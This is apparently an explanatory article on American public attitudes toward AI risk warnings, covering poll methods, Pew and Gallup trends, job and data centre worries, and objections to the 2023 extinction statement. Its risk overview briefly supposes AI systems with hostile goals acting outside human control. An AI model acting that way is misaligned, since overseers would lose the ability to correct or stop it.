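# Public attitudes toward AI and the divided response to AI risk warnings on social media

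## AI warnings, their audience and how opinion is measured

An AI risk warning is a public statement that artificial intelligence may cause serious harm, from job losses to human extinction. Scientists and writers have issued such warnings for decades, but they reached a mass audience only after the chatbot ChatGPT came out in late 2022. By 2026, some of the most prominent warnings came from the heads of the companies that build the technology. Most Americans tell pollsters that they want AI regulation, yet few name AI among the country's main problems. On social media, the same warning draws alarm from some readers and mockery from others. Researchers disagree about whether people who distrust AI companies dismiss those companies' warnings or take them as admissions. They also disagree about how much anyone can learn about wider public opinion from comment threads, which only a small share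 of the public writes. Most of the data come from the United States.

### Kinds of warning and kinds of speaker

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, groups the dangers of AI into three kinds. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and making biological weapons. Malfunctions range from chatbots inventing facts to loss of control, where AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks, such as job losses, arise from the technology's widespread use by people and firms. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, listed five dangers: AI systems with hostile goals of their own, terrorists using AI to cause destruction, rulers or firms using it to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very fast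 change.

Neither list has a heading for extinction, which is a possible result of several of the dangers. A takeover by uncontrolled AI systems could kill everyone, and in principle so could a virus designed with AI's help. An extinction warning (a warning that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all people) therefore describes the scale of the harm but often not how it would happen. Someone who finds the word "extinction" absurd may still find a warning about engineered viruses plausible.

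People can check some of these warnings more easily than others. AI-assisted scams are well documented. On jobs, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect on overall employment by early 2026, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. For dangers that depend on future systems, the evidence comes largely from modelling, laboratory studies and theory, and most people have to rely on someone else's judgment.

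The source of a warning matters because speakers differ in what they know and what they stand to gain or lose. Company leaders see systems that the public has not seen, and they profit from them. Employees share some of that inside knowledge and may give up a salary to speak, as Jacob Coxon did. His post about resigning from Anthropic went viral in September 2026. Academics usually have less access and less money at stake, while campaigners are trying to bring about a pause or a ban.

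### Concern, likelihood, priority and policy

Press coverage of polls tends to confuse four things that pollsters measure with different questions. Concern is how worried people say they are. Likelihood is how probable they think an outcome is. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things they care or vote about. Policy support is agreement with a measure such as a pause in AI development.

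A hypothetical poll respondent, Carol, says she is "very" concerned that AI might end the human race, because that would be very bad. Asked how likely it is within ten years, she says "slightly", and if pressed for a number she would say two in a hundred. Asked to name the most important problem facing the country, she doesn't think of AI and says the price of groceries. She also supports a law that would make companies pause work on the most advanced systems, because a pause wouldn't affect her and she doesn't trust the companies. Her answers are consistent, but four headlines could describe her as fearing extinction, doubting it, having no interest in AI and wanting to halt it.

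Real surveys show the same spread. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, questioned 2,444 US adults:

| What the researchers asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| Worry about AI in daily life | 28% worried a fair amount or more |
| Extinction from AI within 10 years | 9% thought it at least moderately likely |
| Extinction from AI within 50 years | 22% thought it at least moderately likely |
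| The single likeliest cause of human extinction | 4% chose AI, 42% nuclear war |
| A pause on some AI research | 51% in favour, 25% against |

The levels are out of date, as responses to a question Pew Research Center has repeated since 2021 show that concern has since risen, but the differences between the rows are still useful. Rethink Priorities separated worry from likelihood because of an earlier YouGov poll, in which 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Some of those people may have meant that the outcome was probable, others that it would be terrible, and others that they actually worried about it.

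Measuring the salience of an issue requires a separate question. Gallup (2026) asks Americans to name the country's most important problem without offering a list. In July 2026, 28% named the government or poor leadership and 12% named immigration. Fewer than 0.5% gave an answer that Gallup classifies as "advancement of computers/technology". The figure for that category was 1% in both August and September, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table.

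Other polls seem to contradict this. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that some 81% of voters called it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that the polling firm Blue Rose Research found AI to be a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. But in Gallup's July table, abortion and the environment each stood at 1% and guns below that, so AI can outrank all of them and still be very few people's main worry. The 81% figure probably overstates concern, because voters were asked about AI directly and few people will tell a pollster that a plan is unimportant. Gallup's figure is probably too low, since someone who fears that AI will take their job may simply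 answer "jobs", which Gallup counts under unemployment.

### How surveys work, and how they go wrong

Researchers draw a probability sample at random from a list covering nearly the whole population. Gallup dials random telephone numbers. Other organisations pick home addresses at random from US Postal Service files and invite the residents onto an online panel. An opt-in panel consists of people who volunteered to take surveys, often through an advertisement or a website that offers rewards.

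Both kinds need weighting, because some groups answer more readily than others. In July 2026, Gallup surveyed 704 people aged 55 or over and only 205 aged 18 to 34. It weighted the older group down to the equivalent of 484 people and the younger group up to 311, so each young respondent counted as about one and a half people. Weighting corrects the mix of ages, but the young people who answered may still differ from those who did not. If people who join online panels use AI more than others of the same age and education, weighting by age and education will not correct for the difference.

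The margin of error measures how far a poll's result may be from the true figure because the sample was drawn by chance. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the typical chance error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is largest when *p* is one half. A range of 1.96 times this error on either side of the poll's result contains the true figure in 95 samples out of 100. Since 1.96 × 0.5 = 0.98, the margin is at most 0.98/√*n*. For a poll of 2,064 people, this is 0.98/45.4, or about 2.2 percentage points, so a reported 50% means roughly 48% to 52%. Chance alone can produce a gap of about 3 points between two polls of that size.

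Weighting widens a poll's margin of error because a few respondents count for more of the result. For Gallup's 1,200 interviews, the formula for an unweighted random sample gives a margin of 2.8 percentage points, but Gallup reports 4, about what the formula would give for 600 interviews.

A poll's margin of error doesn't account for bias in its sample. Researchers can estimate that bias by asking people questions whose answers can be checked against official records. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023) compared six samples, totaling 29,937 US adults, against 28 known figures. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Among adults under 30, the opt-in error reached 11.2 points. Much of the opt-in error came from what the researchers call bogus respondents, who click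 "yes" whatever the question. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability panels. If an opt-in poll finds that 8% of the public agrees with a startling claim about AI, all of that agreement may come from bogus respondents.

The probability panels did badly on one measure, overstating turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while the opt-in samples came within 3 points. Enns and Marshall (2026) go further in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, arguing that random selection is no longer an informative sign of accuracy. Both work for Verasight, which runs both kinds of survey. The Pew test can't be repeated for AI attitudes because there is no official record of how worried Americans are. Random selection is still a reason to give a poll more weight, but a weaker reason than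 it used to be.

Honest respondents also tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a web survey of 2,519 US adults in October 2025. In it, 69.5% agreed that AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two statements are compatible, and many of these people may have meant both answers. But a pollster who asked only one of the questions could report either majority fear or majority hope, depending on which one they chose.

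Question wording can change poll results substantially. Early in 2023, a Monmouth University poll found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. A few months later, a Rethink Priorities poll found 48%. Monmouth's interviewers had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and Rethink Priorities had offered more finely graded answers. The samples also differed, so wording may not explain the whole 39-point gap. Still, a gap that large suggests that many respondents had no settled view and formed one when asked. Rethink Priorities raised this concern about its own questions and called such answers pseudo-opinions.

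For the same reason, a change over time means little unless the question stays the same. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that comparable long-run data on AI opinion are rare. One exception is a YouGov survey that has asked working Americans since January 2021 whether machines will take over their work.

### Why posts and comments are not a sample

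People who reply to a post on X (formerly Twitter) choose themselves rather than being drawn at random, so the margin of error above does not apply to two thousand replies as it would to a poll of two thousand people. Most people who read a post write nothing, and a small minority of accounts produces most of what appears on any large platform. If a warning gets a million views and 2,000 replies, and each view and each reply comes from a different person, 99.8% of the audience has stayed silent. The silent readers may be calmer or more frightened than those who replied, or they may have been too busy to reply.

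The audience is not a random sample either. Platforms' ranking software favours posts that a given user seems likely to react to. A warning about AI goes first to people who already follow its author or the subject, and an angry reply that attracts more replies can appear above a hundred mild ones. Commenters may also live anywhere, so their views can't be compared directly with a survey of American adults, and some accounts are automated.

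X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so one person can add several views by seeing the post on a phone and again on a laptop. Views also don't measure agreement, since a reader who thinks the author is a fraud adds as much to the total as one who is persuaded. Likes are a better measure of agreement, but someone who likes a resignation post may be expressing admiration for the resignation rather than an opinion about extinction.

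One advantage of comments over most polls is that people give their reasons unprompted and in their own words. Readers can find an objection in a thread that no pollster thought to ask about, although they cannot tell from it how many people share that objection.

### Source credibility

Psychologists studied distrusted messengers long before AI. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students a booklet of four short articles on antihistamine drugs, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Every student read about the same topics, but the source named under each article varied. The submarine article carried the name of either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students considered trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% considered trustworthy. The main analysis used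 the 61 students who attended all three sessions.

Students learned the facts equally well from either source, but their opinions moved towards the article's conclusion in a net 23.0% of cases with a trusted name and 6.6% with a distrusted one. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, with figures of about 12% for trusted names and 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss suggested that this "sleeper effect" occurs because people stop connecting the content with the source, so their resistance fades while some of the argument remains. They expected no such effect when a speaker and a position are so closely linked that thinking of the issue brings the speaker to mind. That exception may well apply to a famous AI executive who talks about AI.

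The students rated the sources only on trustworthiness. *Visualizing the Invisible* recounts that two years later Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley set out the theory that credibility has two parts, expertise and trustworthiness. Expertise is a speaker's ability to know the truth about a topic. Trustworthiness depends on whether the audience thinks the speaker wants to tell the truth or bend it for gain. An audience can rate the same speaker highly on one and poorly on the other. *The Effect of Top-Level Domains and Advertisements on Health Web Site Credibility* describes focus groups on medicines in which some people treated drug companies as the official source, while others preferred government agencies and universities because they seemed impartial. AI company leaders are in much the same position as the drug companies.

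A source's credibility has a moderate effect on persuasion. A meta-analysis cited in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* puts it at 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations right after people hear a message. This means the average person who hears a credible source is persuaded more than about 65% of those who hear a less credible one. *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information* describes the findings as inconclusive on whether expertise or trustworthiness matters more.

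### Two meanings of polarisation

For surveys, the most important sense of polarisation is a widening gap between groups' views. An evenly divided public is not polarised by party if Democrats and Republicans are divided in the same way. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the overheated warnings of 2023 and 2024 had made it inevitable that the issue would become culturally polarised. Three months before his essay, perceptions of risk showed little sign of a partisan gap. Eom and colleagues found that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans rated AI as highly risky for society, a difference well within sampling error. Views differed more by age, with 57.4% of those aged 18 to 25 giving that rating, against 44.1% of those aged 65 and over.

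The word also refers to hostility between groups, which political scientists often measure by asking people how warmly they feel towards the other party. Partisans can detest each other and still agree about AI. But this agreement is fragile, because a partisan cue, a signal from a party's leaders about which position their side takes, can divide voters who had agreed on an issue.

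## Five years of rising concern in one Pew survey question

Since November 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans six times how they feel about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life". Respondents can say they are more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. They belong to a standing panel recruited at random, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). The June 2026 wave included 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

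| Survey date | More excited | Equally both | More concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| December 2022 | 15% | 46% | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 10% | 36% | 52% |
| August 2024 | 11% | 38% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| June 2026 | 9% | 37% | 52% |

Concern rose by 15 points in all, and 14 of those came between December 2022 and August 2023. ChatGPT had been public for less than two weeks when the December wave began. By August it was famous, and hundreds of AI scientists and executives had signed a public warning about extinction. There was no wave in between, so the series can't show whether ChatGPT or the warnings contributed more to the rise. Most of the change came from the share answering "equally", which fell by 10 points, while the share who were mainly excited fell by 5.

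The wording changed once, when Pew dropped the 2021 question's opening definition of AI as computer programs that learn human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. This made little visible difference, since concern was 37% before the change and 38% after. The big jump came between two waves with identical wording. The small changes since 2023 could all be due to chance.

The question measures whether respondents feel more concerned or more excited, but not how strongly they feel. Someone who finds AI search results mildly annoying and someone who expects to lose their career to a chatbot may both answer "more concerned". People who were already concerned in 2023 could be far more worried today without changing the figure. The phrase "in daily life" also prompts respondents to think of tools they know, so the 52% is a poor guide to how many people fear extinction.

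### The young catch up with the old

McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, break down the same answers by age. These are the shares who were more concerned than excited:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
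| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

The national figure has been flat since 2023 partly because two age groups moved in opposite directions. Concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The older group was 17 points more concerned than the younger in 2023 but 8 points less concerned by 2026. Margins of error are wider for age groups than for the whole sample, but the decline among people aged 50 to 64 is unlikely to be due to chance because it continued through three successive waves.

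The under-30s of 2026 are partly different people from the under-30s of 2021, since anyone who was 25 or older then has left the group. But turnover can't explain much of the recent rise, because only about a twelfth of the group changes each year. For turnover alone to produce the 8-point increase between 2025 and 2026, nearly all the arriving 18-year-olds would have to be worried and almost none of the departing 29-year-olds.

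Gallup found the same pattern. Its *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on an annual survey with Bentley University, reports that 47% of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. Among all adults, the figure fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Pew's national figure did not dip. The questions differ, and someone can stay worried about AI while believing it has so far done as much good as harm, the answer 52% gave Gallup in 2026.

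In spring 2026 a graduation audience booed the real estate executive Gloria Caulfield for calling AI the next Industrial Revolution. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) treats the incident as a sign of wider hostility toward AI. A booing crowd, like a comment thread, is not a random sample, but in this case the surveys support the impression it gave.

### Lost jobs and cured diseases

Fear for jobs is the most obvious reason for the change among young adults. In 2024, 64% of Americans told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. By June 2026, 71% said so, and only 5% expected more jobs. McClain and Park report that the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% among adults under 30. Gallup, which asks about the next ten years, found in 2026 that 79% expected fewer jobs, up from 73% a year earlier. Among under-30s, that figure rose from 62%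 to 75%, while the share expecting AI to add jobs fell from 14% to 5%.

Expecting job losses doesn't always make people more concerned about AI overall. Among Americans aged 50 to 64, the share who foresaw fewer jobs rose from 69% to 72% between 2024 and 2026, while the share mainly concerned about AI fell from 56% to 47%. Some of them may be close enough to retirement to think the losses will affect other people. Fewer people worry about their own work than expect job losses overall. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, found that 41% of workers were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

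The largest survey of specific hopes and fears about AI was commissioned by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and has an interest in the results. The polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). The national margin of error is only 0.6 points, but YouGov's panel is opt-in.

Job loss was the most common fear, at 64%, and the top one in every state. Cognitive dependency, or losing the ability to think for oneself, was second at 56%, and misinformation was third at 52%. Respondents named criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". Anthropic counted anyone who gave more than the lowest answer on a five-point scale as worried, so the 64% includes people whose worry is mild. Even by that broad definition, only three of the 20 listed harms worried most respondents.

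Asked to pick their top three hopes for AI from a list, 48% of respondents chose curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's. Helping people with disabilities came second, at 36%. AI companies have reason to like this result, but a person who expects little good from AI could still choose "curing diseases" from such a list.

Independent evidence still supports the Pew finding. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) combines a spring and a summer survey that together covered AI's likely effect in 13 areas. Medical research was the only area where optimists outnumbered pessimists, by 57% to 16%. Respondents were most pessimistic about privacy and data security, where 6% expected a positive effect and 69% a negative one.

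Americans are much less hopeful than AI experts about AI's effect on medical care. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites 2024 surveys in which 84% of AI experts and 44% of the public expected that effect to be positive. For AI's effect on how people do their jobs, the figures were 73% and 23%. The experts were authors and speakers at AI conferences, who know more about the technology than most people and are also more likely to make a living from it.

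### Does using AI make people accept it?

Concern about AI has persisted as chatbot use has spread, although people often become less alarmed by new technologies as they get used to them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026) found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in summer 2024, although the question had changed slightly. About a quarter used one every day. Yet 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected it to be good, and 63% thought it was advancing too quickly.

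Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, but adults under 30 are the most pessimistic about AI. Among them, 48% expect it to harm society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

Among individuals, greater use of AI does go with greater acceptance. In the summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, income, party and several other traits. Having heard a lot about AI made no difference once they accounted for use. Anthropic found a similar gap over jobs, with 54% of people who use AI daily at work worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who never use it.

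These comparisons can't show whether using AI eases people's concerns or whether people who dislike AI avoid using it. Anthropic suspects something like the second explanation for its heaviest users, nearly two-thirds of whom describe themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public.

Suppose, though, that using chatbots does make people less pessimistic, and by as much as the Annenberg figures allow. Chatbot use rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026. If all those new users had moved from the non-users' level of pessimism (54%) to the heavy users' level (29%), national pessimism would have fallen by 4 points (0.16 × 25). If they had become light users instead, it would have fallen by about 2. A few months of bad news could cancel out either drop. National concern could therefore stay flat even if familiarity softens individual attitudes, because the effect is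 too small to shift national opinion much.

Among the young, concern rose by 16 points in the same two years, so something else far outweighed any such effect. One reason may be that people judge their own use of AI separately from its effect on everyone else. A student, for example, can rely on ChatGPT for her coursework and also expect it to take the job she is studying for. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity, while only 5% thought chatbots hurt it.

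### Extinction likely, but not a top issue

Such widespread concern has had little effect on which issues voters call important. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the online magazine The Argument conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In it, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all respondents said extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

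That quarter includes voters who rank AI third, behind prices and healthcare, so "don't care" is too strong. If 25 of the 27 points come from people who left AI out of their top two issues, only about 2 points come from those who put it first or second. That would be roughly a third of the 6% who ranked AI that high, not far above the 27% among voters in general. This is a loose estimate because the figures are rounded and the group is small, but it suggests that most people for whom AI is a leading issue have something other than extinction in mind.

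A different question can make AI look far more prominent. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports a survey by the research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. That survey covered other countries and asked people to look ahead, and many who expect AI to become a serious problem may not yet think it should decide their vote.

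Jain argues that AI's dangers will stay theoretical for voters until they see the effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. He compares AI to abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022.

### Data centres and power bills

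AI runs on computers in data centres, which some people already see in their daily lives. *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a quarter of Americans had heard nothing about data centres. Even so, 38% of adults thought they were mostly bad for home energy costs, while 6% thought they were mostly good. For local jobs, 25% saw a benefit and 15% saw a harm. Among those who had heard a lot about data centres, 67% said they were bad for energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little.

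By March, Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found that 71% opposed building a data centre nearby, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% opposed local data centres, but 30% of its respondents took neither side. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed, almost the same as Gallup's figure.

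Opposition to the buildings then rose from 49% to 61% between the Annenberg surveys of February–March and June–July, while support fell from 21% to 14%. With neutral answers again left out, the opponents' share rose from 70% to 81%. People did not become more pessimistic about AI in general over the same months. The share who expected it to be bad for the country stayed about level, at 42% and then 39%.

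Opponents' reasons fit that reading. When Gallup asked them to explain their opposition in their own words, half mentioned the resources that data centres use, with water and energy each coming up in 18% of answers. About a fifth mentioned traffic, crowding or other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the relatively few remaining answers were about AI itself. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, heavy AI users were also nearly as likely to be opposed as people who never use it, at 60% and 64%.

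Rising power bills have spread resentment of data centres beyond the places where companies want to build them. Pew Research Center's *Many Americans hold utility companies responsible for their rising home energy bills* (2026) found that three-quarters of adults had seen their energy costs rise in recent years. Of these, 64% called utility companies' desire for profit a major reason. Particle.news' *Most Americans See Utility Profits Behind Rising Home Energy Bills* reports that 43% in the same survey said the same of data centres.

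In March 2026 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a pledge at the White House to pay the full cost of the energy their data centres need. Two months later, Consumer Reports' *New survey finds Americans are skeptical of Big Tech's pledge* (2026) found that a large majority doubted such promises. Local resistance was already affecting the industry, with developers cancelling a record number of data centres in the first quarter of the year, according to Heatmap Pro figures cited by Axios.

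### Why Americans worry more than most

In spring 2025 Pew asked its question about concern and excitement in 25 countries. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that in the median country 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited. In the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, about half were more concerned. Only Italy matched the American figure, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), while South Korea was lowest at 16% and India was at 19%.

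One possible explanation is that Americans don't expect their government to keep AI under control. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos in which 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country. The average was 54%, and Singapore, where people are much more optimistic about AI, had the highest share at 81%. But distrust of government can't be the whole explanation, because Italians, who worry as much as Americans, were close to the average at 50%, and South Koreans, who worry least, were below it at 46%.

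Expectations about work fit those cases better. In the Stanford HAI compilation, more than 60% of people in South Korea and India expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while 67% of Americans expected it to eliminate jobs. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* also notes that excitement about AI seems to go with a country's economic outlook. Workers in a fast-growing economy may find it easier to believe that new jobs will replace the old ones. Employees in India and China also report using AI at work far more than Americans do. However, online surveys in emerging economies tend to reach younger, more urban and better educated people, who may be more enthusiastic about AI than the rest of the population.

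Age may also explain part of the difference. In most of the 25 countries, younger adults are much less worried than older adults, which lowers the national average. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those aged 18 to 34. Poushter and colleagues found only a small age gap in the United States, and concern among Americans under 30 has since risen by another 8 points.

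## The 2023 extinction statement and why some people rejected it

The best-known extinction warning of 2023 came between the Pew surveys of December 2022 and August 2023, which recorded the jump in concern. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers "such as pandemics and nuclear war". More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.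 No leader of Meta had signed.

The organisers deliberately kept the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* to one sentence. In the preamble, they wrote that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to show how many experts took those risks seriously. The statement left out how AI might kill everyone, how soon, and what governments should do about it. People with very different views on those questions could all sign, but it gave sceptical readers no argument to weigh.

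Even so, Rethink Priorities (2023) estimated that 59% of US adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, based on a survey of 2,407 US adults from the opt-in panel Prolific on 2 and 3 June. When it asked about support instead of agreement, 58% were in favour and 22% opposed.

Other groups responded very differently to the same wording. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the statement, and a 2024 survey in which about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. They also asked people who came to Harvard in March 2026 to hear Soares talk about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, both before and after the event. This audience was self-selected, as commenters on a thread are. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 93% agreed beforehand and 96% afterwards.

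### Why 342 people disagreed

To find out why people rejected the statement, Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 Americans through Prolific who had not taken part in its earlier AI surveys. Participants said whether they agreed with the statement and briefly explained why in their own words. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the comments of the 342 who disagreed.

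One researcher sorted the comments into recurring themes, and a second reviewed the work and recoded the comments. A comment could count under several themes, but only for what it stated. For example, "AI is nothing to worry about" did not count as a denial that AI could cause extinction. The researchers did not weight this sample, and half of those who disagreed were about 30 or younger, so the percentages may not hold for opponents of the statement in general.

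| What the objection denies | Theme | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|---|
| That AI ranks with the other dangers | Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| That the danger is real | AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| | AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| | The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| | AI has no physical body | 0.6% |
| That the danger is near | AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
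| That people could lose control | Humans will stay in control | 8.8% |
| That the speakers can be trusted | No such theme reported | – |
| None of these directly | AI brings benefits | 8.8% |

The most common objection was to the comparison between AI and other dangers. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Many brought up climate change, which the statement had not mentioned, and one thought climate change would wipe people out "way way sooner" than AI could. The wording invited this response, since some readers may have taken "alongside" to mean that AI was as dangerous as nuclear war, and others only that it belonged on the same list. Someone who didn't think AI was as dangerous as nuclear war could still want strict rules for it, and one person who rejected the comparison also admitted to being "not the biggest fan of AI".

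Younger people made this objection more often, with 43.3% of those below the median age saying other things mattered more, compared with 27.8% of those above it. The researchers had not set out to test for an age difference and wanted a larger study to confirm it, but it would help to explain two poll results that seem to conflict. In the June poll, people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with the statement. Yet in an April 2023 YouGov poll of 1,000 adult citizens, 60% of those under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among those aged 65 and over. Many young people apparently took the danger seriously but disagreed with the statement because they thought something else, often the climate, should come first. It would therefore be a mistake to count everyone who disagreed as a sceptic about AI risk.

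Outright disbelief was the second most common reason. Eighty people wrote that AI would not cause extinction, often without saying why. Some of them feared other harms instead, such as governments using AI against their own citizens. A smaller number thought AI was not intelligent enough to be dangerous, or that without consciousness or emotions it would have no reason to take over. Two people pointed out that it has no body. Some comments fall under more than one of these themes, so at most about 30% of the 342 denied the danger, fewer than objected to the ranking.

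Another 74 people said that AI was not a threat yet. One complained, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages." Another remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years had passed. Rethink Priorities remarked that many people treated AI's present weakness as enough reason not to worry about it now. That reasoning holds only if there will be time to act once the danger is obvious. When the statement came out, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had argued against waiting, pointing out that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19".

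The 30 people who trusted humans to control AI mostly reasoned that people program it, so it can only do what they tell it to. One argued that companies must already have full control, since their chatbots refuse to produce illegal or sexual content. Another, who admitted not fully understanding AI, asked why nobody could just shut the computer off. Rethink Priorities thought many of these comments came from misunderstandings. Developers train a chatbot on huge amounts of text rather than writing its answers line by line, and it can behave in ways they did not intend.

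Experts share some of these objections, though. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. Of these, 35% agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, 43% that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 42% that AI better at research than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, so the percentages are rough. The least worried respondents tended to know the least about AI safety research, but they still knew a fair amount about AI.

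### Distrust of the signatories

Distrust of the people behind the warning does not appear among the reported themes. The rarest theme listed came from two people, so distrust was either absent or too scattered for the researchers to count. By comparison, 80 people denied that AI would cause extinction. The closest remark to an attack on the messengers was "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies", which questions their judgment but not their honesty.

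One respondent thought that AI could improve daily life, but complained that the "tech giants" had taken no responsibility for the harm done by social media. For that reason, the respondent could see why others opposed AI. One comment isn't enough to establish how common this reaction was.

The study is a weak test of distrust because, according to Rethink Priorities' description, respondents saw the sentence but not the list of names. Those who had missed the news in May would not have known that Altman or Amodei had signed, so they could hardly have accused the two men of exaggerating the danger to sell their products, an accusation that became familiar later. A proper test would show the same sentence to two groups and name the executives to only one, much as Hovland and Weiss did with the submarine article.

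Rethink Priorities also warned that people may not know their real reasons for an opinion. Someone who dislikes technology executives might reject the statement on instinct and then write that nuclear war is worse. Even so, commenters gave many reasons for rejecting the extinction warning without mentioning who had signed it.

### Four percent for AI and 42% for nuclear war

In April 2023, before the statement came out, a Rethink Priorities poll found that only 4% of respondents thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction. More chose nuclear war (42%), climate change (27%), an asteroid (9%) or a pandemic (8%). Two months later, most Americans agreed that the risk of extinction from AI belonged alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

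The share who worried only a little or not at all about AI in daily life was 71% in April and 68% in June, so opinion had not shifted much. The two results are compatible because the questions measure different things.

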